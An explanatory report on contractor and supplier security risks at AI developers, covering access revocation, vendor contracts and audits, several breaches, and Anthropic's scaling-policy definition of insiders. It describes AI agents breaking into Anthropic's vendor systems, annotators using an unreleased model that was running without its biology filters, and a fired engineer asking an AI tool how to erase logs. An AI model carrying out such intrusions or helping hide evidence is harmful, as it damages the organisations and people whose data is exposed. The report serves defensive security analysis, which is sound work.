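| Who used the model? | Not stated | A small Discord group, with help from one contractor's access | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How did they reach it? | Reportedly through a vendor environment | The contractor's access and a guess at the model's location | An API key obtained through a flaw |
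| What did they reach? | Nothing known beyond the vendor environment | Mythos Preview, and perhaps other unreleased models | Several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview |
| For how long? | Not stated | From the day of the announcement, and still in use two weeks later | The route stayed open for several weeks |

The two accounts probably describe the same incident, since the month, the model and the type of supplier match. But the Risk Report refers to several contractors, while Bloomberg described one contractor and a group of outsiders. The contractors could have shared the key with the group, or there could have been two incidents. Bloomberg seems to be the only source for the role of the Mercor data.

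If Anthropic's April statement was right, the vendor environment kept the users out of the company's internal systems. But it included a way to reach the models, and the limits on which models each contractor could use were too weak. Shane Fry, technology chief at the security company RunSafe Security, told Underhill that the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". If so, knowing the name was enough to get access. Underhill suggests addresses that are harder to guess, but these stop protecting the models once someone leaks them. It would be more reliable for the server to check, on every request, whether the account has permission to use that model.

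The same check would have helped Anthropic detect the unauthorized use. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group gave Mythos Preview simple jobs, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Monitoring only for hacking requests would not have flagged these jobs, but comparing the models each contractor used with the models in their assignment could have raised an alarm at the first request. Anthropic instead learned of the problem from a tip.

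David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. His worry is reasonable, but the reported route seems to have run through a labelling vendor, so Anthropic could have halved its list of partner companies without closing that route.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, overlooked this route more generally. In a later report, quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that the first "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Annotators work on these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

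### Why removal fails more often for outsiders

When an employee leaves, the personnel department has to stop their salary, and a company can link its payroll system to its user accounts so that one entry ends both. A contractor isn't on the payroll, so this link doesn't cover them. The developer pays the supplier's invoice, which may cover twenty people and arrive a month later, and the supplier's contract can run for another year after one of its workers has gone.

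The supplier knows when the work ends, but it loses little by reporting this late unless the customer has set a deadline, which PS-7 leaves to the customer. A worker who moves to another customer's project still works for the supplier, so the supplier's personnel department may not treat the move as a departure.

Even with prompt notice, the developer has to find everything the contractor could use. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Breach That Did Not Need a Hacker*, which analyses a breach at the US bank FinWise, notes that one missed system can leave a former worker with access for months or longer. If a contractor has accounts on 20 systems and the IT department closes each one correctly 99 percent of the time, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one stays open. At that rate, if 300 contractors leave in a year, about 55 would keep some access.

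Some access doesn't belong to one person. If a supplier's team shares an account and one member leaves, the developer can't close the account without locking out everyone else, so it has to change the password and give the new one to the people who remain. Keys used by software are even harder to switch off. An engineer may create one for a test script, and a year later nobody remembers whether the script is still needed. The IT department may leave the key active for fear of breaking something.

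Closing accounts also does nothing about files the contractor has already copied to a personal drive.

### A contractor who leaves on a Friday

Suppose a contractor's job ends at 17:00 on Friday. The supplier reports this at 09:00 on Monday, and the developer's IT department disables the contractor's main account at 10:00. The contractor also knows a password that the supplier's team shares, and has a separate key that never expires.

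The main account stayed open for 65 hours after the job ended: seven on Friday evening, 48 over the weekend and ten on Monday. Someone could copy about 290 gigabytes in that time over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second.

| Time | What happens | What still works | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 17:00 | The job ends, and nobody tells the developer | Everything | An end date of 17:00 on Friday, set when the job began |
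| Saturday and Sunday | Nobody is checking | Everything | An alarm when a contractor signs in outside agreed hours |
| Monday, 09:00 | The supplier reports the departure | Everything | A sponsor who reports it on Friday |
| Monday, 10:00 | IT disables the main account | Sessions already open, the shared password and the key | Ending all sessions; individual accounts in place of shared ones |
| The following weeks | Nobody looks for the key | The key and any copied files | An expiry date on every key; files that never leave a remote desktop |

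The developer could miss most of this delay in its own statistics. The IT department acted one hour after the supplier's message, so a report on its response times would show one hour. The developer should instead measure from the end of the work, and ask the sponsor when that was.

An end date on the main account is the simplest way to close the 65-hour gap, because nobody has to remember to send a message. The key would still work unless it also expired or was disabled when its owner's account closed. If a review found it 60 days after the contractor left, the key would have worked for 1,440 hours, about 22 times as long as the main account. A developer could reduce the danger in the meantime by accepting the key only from the vendor environment. The contractor then couldn't use it from their own computer, but a colleague still inside the environment could use it.

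Disabling a non-employee's main account may not end their access to every service they use through it. Many services check a password only when someone signs in, so a browser session that is already open can keep working after the IT department disables the account. The department has to end those sessions separately.

An abrupt dismissal is more dangerous than a job that ends as planned, because the worker may be angry and nobody has set an end date.

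### The Akhter brothers at Opexus

The Washington company Opexus supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. Its background checks missed the earlier computer-crime convictions of two of its engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. The agencies did not employ the brothers and depended on Opexus to manage the brothers' accounts.

Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, reports that one customer, the agency that insures bank deposits, discovered the convictions and warned Opexus. The company dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed:

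- 4:50 p.m.: Opexus has just fired the brothers. It disables Sohaib's Windows account and has cut his remote connection.
- 4:55 p.m.: Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected.
- 4:56 p.m.: Muneeb blocks other users from an agency's database, then deletes it.
- 4:59 p.m.: Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases.
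- 5:52 p.m.: By now Muneeb has deleted about 96 databases of government information.
- 6:22 p.m.: Muneeb starts copying 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive.

Other accounts differ on the number or timing of the deletions. Claims Journal reports that Mandiant, the security company that investigated the breach, counted more than 30 deleted databases and found that the deletions began during the dismissal meeting. A Justice Department statement republished by HUD OIG, the US housing department's internal watchdog, gives the indictment's figure of 96 but says the deletions took several hours. Whichever timing is right, removing Muneeb's access at the end of the working day would have been too late.

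Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing firearms. Sohaib faces up to 21 years in prison, and the court had planned to sentence him on 9 September. However, the Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December but not which brother it is for. There seems to be no public report of a sentence for either.

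### Which should come first, dismissal or revocation?

American companies often disable workers' accounts before telling them they have lost their jobs. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) calls this neither generous nor humane, but attributes it to the risk of leaving a fired worker with access. The Opexus case supports the practice for people with administrator rights. At the rate in the indictment, Muneeb deleted a database about every 35 seconds, so he could have deleted eight or nine during a five-minute delay.

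Opexus cut Sohaib's access in time, at about the moment it fired him, but failed to cut Muneeb's. The company had decided to dismiss both twins after discovering Sohaib's conviction, so perhaps its instruction to the IT department covered only him. A colleague could have caught the mistake by listing both men's accounts and checking, before the meeting began, that none of them still worked.

Opexus told CyberScoop (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*) that the terminations "were not handled in an appropriate manner" and that it had since retrained its personnel staff. Training may help, but people forget steps under pressure, so a single command that suspends all of a person's accounts, keys and sessions would be more dependable, provided the company keeps a complete list of them.

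After his dismissal, Sohaib also claimed in an email to dozens of government employees that everyone used the same username and password to reach the databases. Investigators were looking into the claim when Bloomberg reported it. If it was true, disabling the brothers' personal accounts would have blocked their usual way into the network but left them with a working database password.

Some of the harm would have happened even if Opexus had cut both brothers' access in time. The 1,805 files were on Muneeb's laptop, so he could probably have copied them without a network connection. Two days later he tried at least three times to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop, and he took a government identity card with him when he drove to Texas on 24 February. Revocation has to cover devices and cards as well as accounts. An employer can't collect a remote worker's devices and cards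 at the door, but it can cancel the cards immediately and set laptops to lock themselves when they haven't contacted the company for a day.

Muneeb had also transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network to computers he controlled. They belonged to people who used the website of the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints. According to the indictment, he got into hundreds of victims' email accounts and kept using the stolen credentials until December 2025, more than nine months after Opexus dismissed him. Opexus could reset the passwords on its own website, but not on the airline, hotel and bank accounts where people had reused them.

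This misuse started before the dismissal. On 1 February, Sohaib looked up one complainant's password in the agency's database and gave it to his brother, who had asked for it. Changing the order of events on 18 February would not have prevented that. Opexus could have stored the passwords in a form that even its engineers couldn't read, or set up an alert for when an engineer looked up a member of the public without a support request.

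Backups seem to have limited the damage from the deletions. Claims Journal reports that several agencies lost public-records requests filed over four days starting on 14 February, which suggests Opexus could restore most of the older data. An AI developer could restore deleted training data from backups too.

Ending a contractor's access before they learn they have been fired requires two companies to coordinate. The supplier usually holds the dismissal meeting, while the developer controls at least some of the accounts. If the supplier fires someone at 16:50 and emails the developer the next morning, the worker keeps access overnight. The supplier therefore has to warn the developer before it tells the worker. If the developer is the one that suspects the worker, it can suspend the accounts before calling the supplier.

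Suspending someone without warning is harsh if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but the developer can restore an account in minutes and pay for the lost hours. Not every departure needs to be handled this way. Most contractors leave because the work is finished, and their access can expire on an end date they have known about since their first day.

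## What can contracts and vendor audits enforce?

A supplier has little reason to warn a developer before dismissing someone, or to report a theft quickly, unless a contract requires it. A contract can also entitle the developer to compensation, or let it end the agreement, if the supplier fails to meet its obligations. But a contract cannot stop someone with a working login from misusing it, and it does not bind an attacker who uses a stolen one.

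### Ranking suppliers by what they can reach

A large developer may buy from hundreds of companies and can't examine them all closely. NIST's Special Publication 800-161, the US government's guide to supply-chain cybersecurity risk, offers a general method. An organisation identifies its most important systems and data and the suppliers that could affect them. It then estimates how likely each supplier is to fail and how much harm would follow, sets stricter terms for the riskier ones, and keeps checking them after signing.

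Spending is a poor guide to this risk. A company may pay a furniture supplier millions without giving it access to its computers, yet pay little for an analytics tool that holds thousands of customers' email addresses. The table applies the method to an AI developer, with illustrative tiers.

| Tier | What the supplier can reach | Typical suppliers | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training methods or unreleased models | Cloud hosts, chip designers, some annotation vendors | The developer's own technical tests, approved workers, regular audits, a rehearsed cut-off |
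| 2 | User data, internal messages, or credentials for other systems | Help desks, analytics tools, personnel and sales software | An independent audit report, limits on the data sent, fast breach notices |
| 3 | Routine business information | Event organisers, translators of public documents | A questionnaire and standard terms |
| 4 | No systems, data or sensitive rooms | Furniture makers | Ordinary purchasing terms |

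The developer also has to check what else each supplier's credentials give access to, and search any files it shares with them for passwords. Otherwise it may put a supplier in tier 3 because the files seem unimportant, even though one of them contains a key to a tier 1 system.

A vendor's tier can change without anyone renegotiating the contract. For example, a vendor might test its software on invented conversations and then start receiving real ones. The employee responsible for the vendor should have to report this change before the developer shares any real conversations, because the purchasing department may not look at the contract again until renewal.

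### What the main clauses do

The contracts in the three cases below aren't public, so this table describes clauses common in technology contracts. Agreements with strategic partners and evaluators have additional terms on intellectual property and publication.

| Clause | What it can prevent | What it only compensates | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Leaks by people who fear a lawsuit or dismissal | Losses from a leak, if the developer can prove its source | A published document or a tip, and sometimes never |
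| Security standards | Basic failures, such as accounts with no second login factor | Losses caused by a missing control | A test, an audit, or the investigation after a theft |
| Flow-down | Weak security at a subcontractor, if the supplier checks | The subcontractor's failures, through a claim against the supplier | A list of subcontractors, or an incident at one of them |
| Audit rights | Neglect by a supplier that expects an inspection | Nothing directly | The audit itself, or a refusal to allow one |
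| Breach-reporting deadline | Further theft, if the notice arrives in time | The extra harm from a late notice, which is hard to measure | Dates in the supplier's logs, or another customer's announcement |
| Deletion | Later theft of old files | Losses from files the supplier should have deleted | Old files turning up in a new breach |
| Liability | Carelessness, if the possible payment is large enough | Part of the loss, up to any cap | A dispute over who pays |
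| Termination | Another loss through the same supplier | Nothing already lost | Accounts or keys that still work after the end date |

A confidentiality clause is harder to enforce when several suppliers have the same document. If a developer gives three annotation vendors the same training instructions and a copy appears online, the developer may be unable to prove which vendor leaked it. Slightly different wording in each vendor's copy would help identify the source.

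Security clauses often require "reasonable" or "industry-standard" protection, terms that mainly lead to legal disputes after a theft. A developer can check compliance with a more specific clause on the first day of the contract. For example, the developer could require every access key to work only from listed network addresses, then test a key from a different address. Specific requirements go out of date, so the contract probably needs a general security duty as well.

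SP 800-161 repeatedly advises organisations to make their main contractors pass security requirements on to subcontractors. The customer usually has no contract with those subcontractors, so it depends on the supplier to enforce the requirements. These flow-down clauses also can't bind the volunteers and companies that give software away. LiteLLM's maintainers, for example, had presumably made no promises to Mercor's customers. An AI developer can instead make its supplier responsible for any outside software the supplier installs.

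Many suppliers would refuse to let every customer inspect their offices and systems, and a company with 5,000 customers would have little choice. They usually offer an outside auditor's report instead. A small vendor that depends on a developer's business may grant it inspection rights, but these help only if the developer carries out inspections.

A reporting deadline depends on which event it is counted from. Suppose a contract gives a supplier 72 hours after confirming a theft to tell its customers. If the supplier confirms a theft 11 days after seeing a strange login, it can wait until two weeks after the login to tell them without breaking the contract. A developer should ask for notice of a credible suspicion and accept that some notices will be false alarms.

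Deletion clauses usually require the supplier to confirm in writing that the files are gone. The developer can use this confirmation in court, but it could be wrong if the supplier forgot a backup.

### Why a liability claim recovers so little

Suppose a developer pays a supplier $2 million a year under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If the supplier causes a $100 million loss, the developer can recover at most $2 million, and only if it proves that the supplier broke the contract.

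The cap also gives the supplier less reason to prevent the loss. If there is a 1 percent chance of such a loss each year, the expected cost is $1 million a year, of which the supplier bears only $20,000. A supplier that considered only its own share would refuse to spend $50,000 a year to remove the risk completely, even though the precaution would be worth 20 times its price. Suppliers also worry about losing customers, although Mercor's valuation doubled within a year of its breach. The developer might do better to pay for the precaution itself than to spend months negotiating a higher cap.

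Contracts often set a higher cap for data breaches. If that cap is five years' fees, the developer in the example could recover up to $10 million, leaving it with 90 percent of the loss. Even if liability is unlimited, the developer can't collect more than the vendor's assets and insurance. A vendor with $15 million in total can't pay $100 million, and trying to collect it could bankrupt a company the developer still needs.

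Many contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If someone leaks a training method, the developer's main loss is its lead over competitors, and a court might not count this. The developer can more easily claim for investigators' fees and letters to affected users, because it has invoices for them. Liability caps often don't apply to gross negligence or deliberate deception, which may be one reason Clorox accuses Cognizant of both over the help-desk calls.

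### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Customers that can't inspect a supplier commonly ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

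ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a company, an outside body checks that the company has a working system for identifying its security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. Customers see the certificate and a description of what it covers, but usually not the results of individual tests, which a Type 2 report includes.

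A supplier decides which of its systems the auditors examine. A report on its main product may leave out the machines its researchers use, even if those machines hold customers' data. A SOC 2 report can also leave out the supplier's own cloud provider, in which case the customer needs a separate report on that provider. The report's findings may also depend on the customer doing certain things, such as telling the supplier when to close an account.

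Auditors generally test samples. Suppose 300 contractors left a supplier during the year and 15 of them kept a working account. An auditor who checks 25 departures at random has about a 26 percent chance of finding none of the 15. The auditor would then truthfully report no exceptions, even though those former workers could still sign in.

Neither document covers whether the developer should have given the supplier the data. A supplier can pass every test while holding a database of customers' identity documents that it never needed. Developers should read the full report and check the systems covered, the dates, the exceptions and the name of the auditor, rather than accept a logo on a website.

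### The allegations against Delve

These checks assume that the audit was real. LiteLLM obtained its certifications through Delve, a compliance firm that sells software to help companies prepare for audits. Critics accuse Delve of helping customers obtain certifications they hadn't earned, and a lawsuit over the Mercor breach names the firm. Tom's Hardware repeats an allegation that fake security credentials from Delve led to the LiteLLM breach.

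Delve denies faking compliance and says that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports. That is how the work is supposed to be divided, but it doesn't fully answer the allegations, because an auditor has a commercial reason not to look too closely if the preparation firm both supplies the evidence and introduces the auditor. No court seems to have ruled on the allegations yet.

Even if the claims are true, their link to the breach is weak. The attackers reached LiteLLM through the Trivy scanner. A company with a genuine SOC 2 report could have used the same scanner that day. A real audit might have led LiteLLM to protect its credentials better, but nobody has shown that it would have stopped this attack.

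A developer can protect itself against a fake report with little effort. It can look up the auditor's licence, phone the firm to confirm that it issued the report, and ask the supplier to demonstrate two or three of the controls. It could also compare reports from suppliers that used the same preparation firm, since identical descriptions of very different companies would be suspicious.

### OpenAI and Mixpanel

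OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. According to HODL FM's *Users' API metadata exposed, company warns of potential phishing attacks*, an unknown attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems on 8 November 2025 and exported a dataset that included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no prompts or API keys.

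Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November, 17 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, reviewed the data and began notifying users. It found no sign that the attack had affected anything outside Mixpanel's systems, and later stopped using Mixpanel.

Ending the contract stopped OpenAI from sending Mixpanel more data, but the attacker still had the data it had stolen. The stolen details were useful for phishing because a criminal could write to customers by name about their accounts. OpenAI could have reduced the loss by sending Mixpanel a random code for each user instead of a name and email address. Analytics tools can use such a code to recognise returning visitors and rarely need their identities.

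### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks AI runs open AI models for other companies. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Three customers later traced their own incidents to Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) sets out their accounts and notes that none of the companies has confirmed that one intrusion caused all three incidents.

| Customer | What the attacker reached | Route | Customer's known response |
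|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' licence images and other personal data | Fireworks' valid credentials for a cloud environment that Uber had built for it | Cut its data connections with Fireworks and notified the people affected |
| Cursor, an AI coding company | Records of its coding agents' work, which contained working credentials | A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Published a security notice |
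| Notion, a workplace software company | Transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant | Data exposed through Fireworks | Published a security advisory |

The Uber breach affected 149,346 people, according to *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (Delgado, 2026). Uber's alerts never went off because the attacker signed in with genuine credentials. An alert based on behaviour might have worked better, such as one triggered when Fireworks' account opened thousands of licence images in an hour or connected from an unfamiliar network.

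The dates also show that a typical reporting deadline might have helped little. Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October and started to contain it. The attacker used the stolen credentials to reach Uber's data on 7 October. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection. A supplier could have met a 72-hour deadline and still reported after the data was taken. A phone call on 6 October might have prevented the loss if Uber had someone ready to disconnect the supplier at once.

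Notion heard from Fireworks on 2 November, 27 days after the first discovery. The delay may have been shorter in practice, because it isn't clear whether the first event or a second one exposed Notion's transcripts. On 23 October, a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines had a security incident, and the next day an attacker used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, which affected more customer data.

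After Cursor's key was stolen, credentials left in the agents' records led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Cursor's marketplace served this version for about 11 hours on 29 October, more than three weeks after Fireworks found the first misuse. By then, cancelling the key given to Fireworks would not have been enough, because the attacker could already have copied the other credentials. Cursor needed to find and replace every password and key in the records.

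Fireworks' first bulletin reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets, but by 9 November the company had found that the attacker reached datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited number of accounts. This comes close to the kind of weight theft for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed public case, though the attacker may not have copied the files, and incomplete weights may be useless. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) adds that Fireworks found no effect on its main service for running models.

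Fireworks blames a group that sells stolen access to AI models, but it hasn't explained how the group first got its credentials. Without that explanation, customers can't tell whether Fireworks broke any security promise, and a claim for damages would be hard to prove.

Uber is offering the affected drivers free credit monitoring and says it has found no misuse of the data so far, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. If the monitoring cost $10 a person, the bill would be about $1.5 million. A supplier could cover that even under the $2 million cap in the earlier example. Contracts compensate for this kind of expense much better than for the loss of a secret.

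### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

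Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but says it never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. A few of the Slack messages might still contain an algorithmic insight or a launch date, so a supplier of ordinary office software may belong in a higher tier than its product suggests.

Cathedral says it ran the test within Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws, took as little data as possible, and reported its findings to Anthropic and the software vendors. Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. The public can't easily judge between these accounts, because Cathedral's report was still a draft in late October and nobody has named the vendors or the flaws.

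According to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*, Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12-hour figure covers only the successful part. The failed attempts are reassuring about Anthropic's software, but its suppliers' software is still a worry because an attacker needs only one way in.

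Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. It has also found no evidence that anyone else used the flaws. But "the same day" seems to mean the day Anthropic noticed. Cathedral got in on 8 October and Anthropic became aware of it on 10 October, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고"*.

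Anthropic could block Cathedral's access, but it couldn't repair another company's software. It could press the vendors for a fix, limit what their products connect to, or replace them. Anthropic also got Cathedral to confirm in writing that it had deleted the data and wouldn't use it. A startup with government contracts and a reputation to protect is probably more likely to keep that promise than a criminal, but Anthropic can't verify that either has kept it.

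Anthropic was itself the supplier to the businesses whose details Cathedral reached. The breach involved about 100 business accounts in South Korea alone, including names, email addresses, account numbers, and usage and spending figures. Anthropic reported it to the Korean privacy regulator on 31 October and told its business customers on 7 November, four weeks after it found out. Those customers had no contract with the vendor whose software failed and probably didn't know which vendor it was, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them about the breach.

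## Do safety commitments and laws cover people outside the payroll?

Few public safety commitments or laws make clear whether a developer is responsible for people employed by its suppliers and partners. A supplier contract protects the developer, which can choose not to enforce it, whereas public commitments and laws are meant to protect everyone else.

### What four developers have promised

Many AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for managing the most severe risks from their models, including theft of the weights. The table compares what four of these companies promise about people with access.

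| Developer and version | What the framework covers | Attackers it excludes | Effect on non-employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Theft by most criminals, corporate spies and "internal employees" | Insiders with access to systems that process weights; states that specifically target Anthropic | Disputed for cloud staff |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Monitoring of insiders, among other plans | No fixed list | Contractors appear only in recommendations for the whole industry |
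| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Malicious actors, "either internal or external" | None in that passage | Covered in principle, without specific duties |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Security recommendations based on RAND's levels | Insiders, where it recommends only SL2 | Depends on the level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Access to the riskiest models limited to a small group | No fixed list | Unclear whether outsiders can join the group |

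OpenAI's wording is the broadest. Its *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), requires safeguards to withstand internal and external attackers. This covers everyone, including contractors, but the passage doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular check on them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, describes the framework's appendix on security controls as mostly principles and themes.

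In May 2026 OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says the older document remains the foundation.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, so RAND's exclusions also apply, and a recommendation of SL2 does not cover insiders. Meta's wording is almost two years old, and the company may have revised it since.

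*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good security and a vague policy would score badly. But phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, whereas Anthropic's policy was specific enough for critics to accuse the company of breaking it.

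### Who counted as an insider at Anthropic?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the ASL-3 Security Standard for, among others, models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Under this standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams and "internal employees".

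A footnote to the word "employees" then excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as those who have persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request time-limited access. Anthropic's promise to stop attackers therefore covers fewer people when more insiders meet this definition.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the point that weights are only as secure as the computers that hold them. It argues that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its models, but probably couldn't, and so was probably breaking its own policy.

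In the debate that followed, an Anthropic employee suggested that some people at these companies counted as sophisticated insiders, which would put them outside the promise. Critics objected that data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft clearly have access to systems that process weights. If such access made someone a sophisticated insider, they estimated, the excluded group might contain 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 readers had expected. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10 percent for 100 people and 92 percent for 2,500.

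The employee replied that the term meant people with authorised access to the weights. The employee said most of them worked at Anthropic, and didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had such access. The promise therefore covered theft by partners' staff who could touch the machines but had no permission to access the weights, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone the promise excluded as a security incident, the employee said.

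This was not a formal ruling. The employee said other people were responsible for the decision, and after asking around still couldn't explain why the footnote referred to systems.

### Testing the readings against the text

A data-centre executive might be able to get to the machines but have no permission to read the weights. Whether safety commitments and laws cover that executive depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider.

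| Who is a sophisticated insider? | Did Anthropic promise to stop this executive? | Support in the text | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an Anthropic employee with access | Yes | The footnote belongs to the words "internal employees" | It leaves contractors who work inside Anthropic unclassified |
| Anyone with access to the machines | No | The footnote refers to systems, not to weights | Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion concern employees |
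| Anyone authorised to reach the weights | Yes | People "request" access through a formal process | The footnote doesn't mention authorisation |

In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justified the May 2025 exclusion by arguing that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" didn't significantly affect the risk. That reasoning depends on the group being small, so it doesn't extend to thousands of people at other companies.

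An older document supports the same reading. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described plans to remove persistent access to the weights and grant temporary access only with a justification and an employee's approval. The footnote's terms, "persistent" and "time-limited" access, closely match this internal procedure. Anthropic also had a separate duty to document how it would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which suggests it distinguished partners from its own staff.

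The text therefore supports the view that Anthropic had promised to stop the executive. The employee's narrower definition leads to the same conclusion, so the two sides agreed more about the promise than it first seemed. They still disagreed about whether Anthropic was keeping it.

That is harder to judge from outside. Defenders pointed to AWS's Nitro System, which is designed to shut out Amazon's own administrators, while critics doubted that current data centres could withstand someone with unlimited physical access. The cheap attacks on memory encryption published in 2025 support the critics' doubts, but nobody has shown that they would extract a large model from GPUs. Anthropic had also promised protection against "most attackers", so it wouldn't necessarily be in breach if one group could succeed.

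The policy gave outsiders no way to settle the matter. If the policy's wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of the policy, and aim to clarify it in the next update.

### What later versions changed

Anthropic had widened the exclusion in version 2.2. Before May 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Critics suspected that Anthropic had dropped a requirement it couldn't meet.

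Anthropic said that stronger protection wasn't warranted, because people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. It gave a different reason in its February 2026 Risk Report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, saying that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons could be true, but in the second Anthropic admitted that it couldn't yet provide the protection, whether or not its models needed it.

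Anthropic rewrote the whole policy that month. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required specific safeguards at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic ended the ambiguity by removing the disputed footnote and its definition, without saying which reading had been right.

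Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, recommends that developers prevent employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round internal rules on how they use models that can automate AI research. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by human insiders. In a November filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for the industry recommendations, based on what it expected from future models.

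Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. Google both hosts Anthropic's models and builds rival ones, so such a regime might justify removing Google as a company from the list of attackers. But it would do little to stop an individual Google employee, such as a technician with debts, from stealing the weights.

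The new policy has at least made some failures public. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. One of these reports disclosed that annotation contractors had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. According to The Next Web, the model ran without the filters that block dangerous biology requests for about two weeks of this unauthorized use, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Contractors had also held 133 million conversations on the same annotation platforms with those filters off. Version 2.2 had required alternative controls, such as vetting and monitoring, for trusted users of models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic could have applied that rule to annotators, but it had overlooked their platforms as a source of risk.

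### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York all have rules on the most capable models. The White House Accord is voluntary.

| Rules | Do they name non-employees? | Who checks? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
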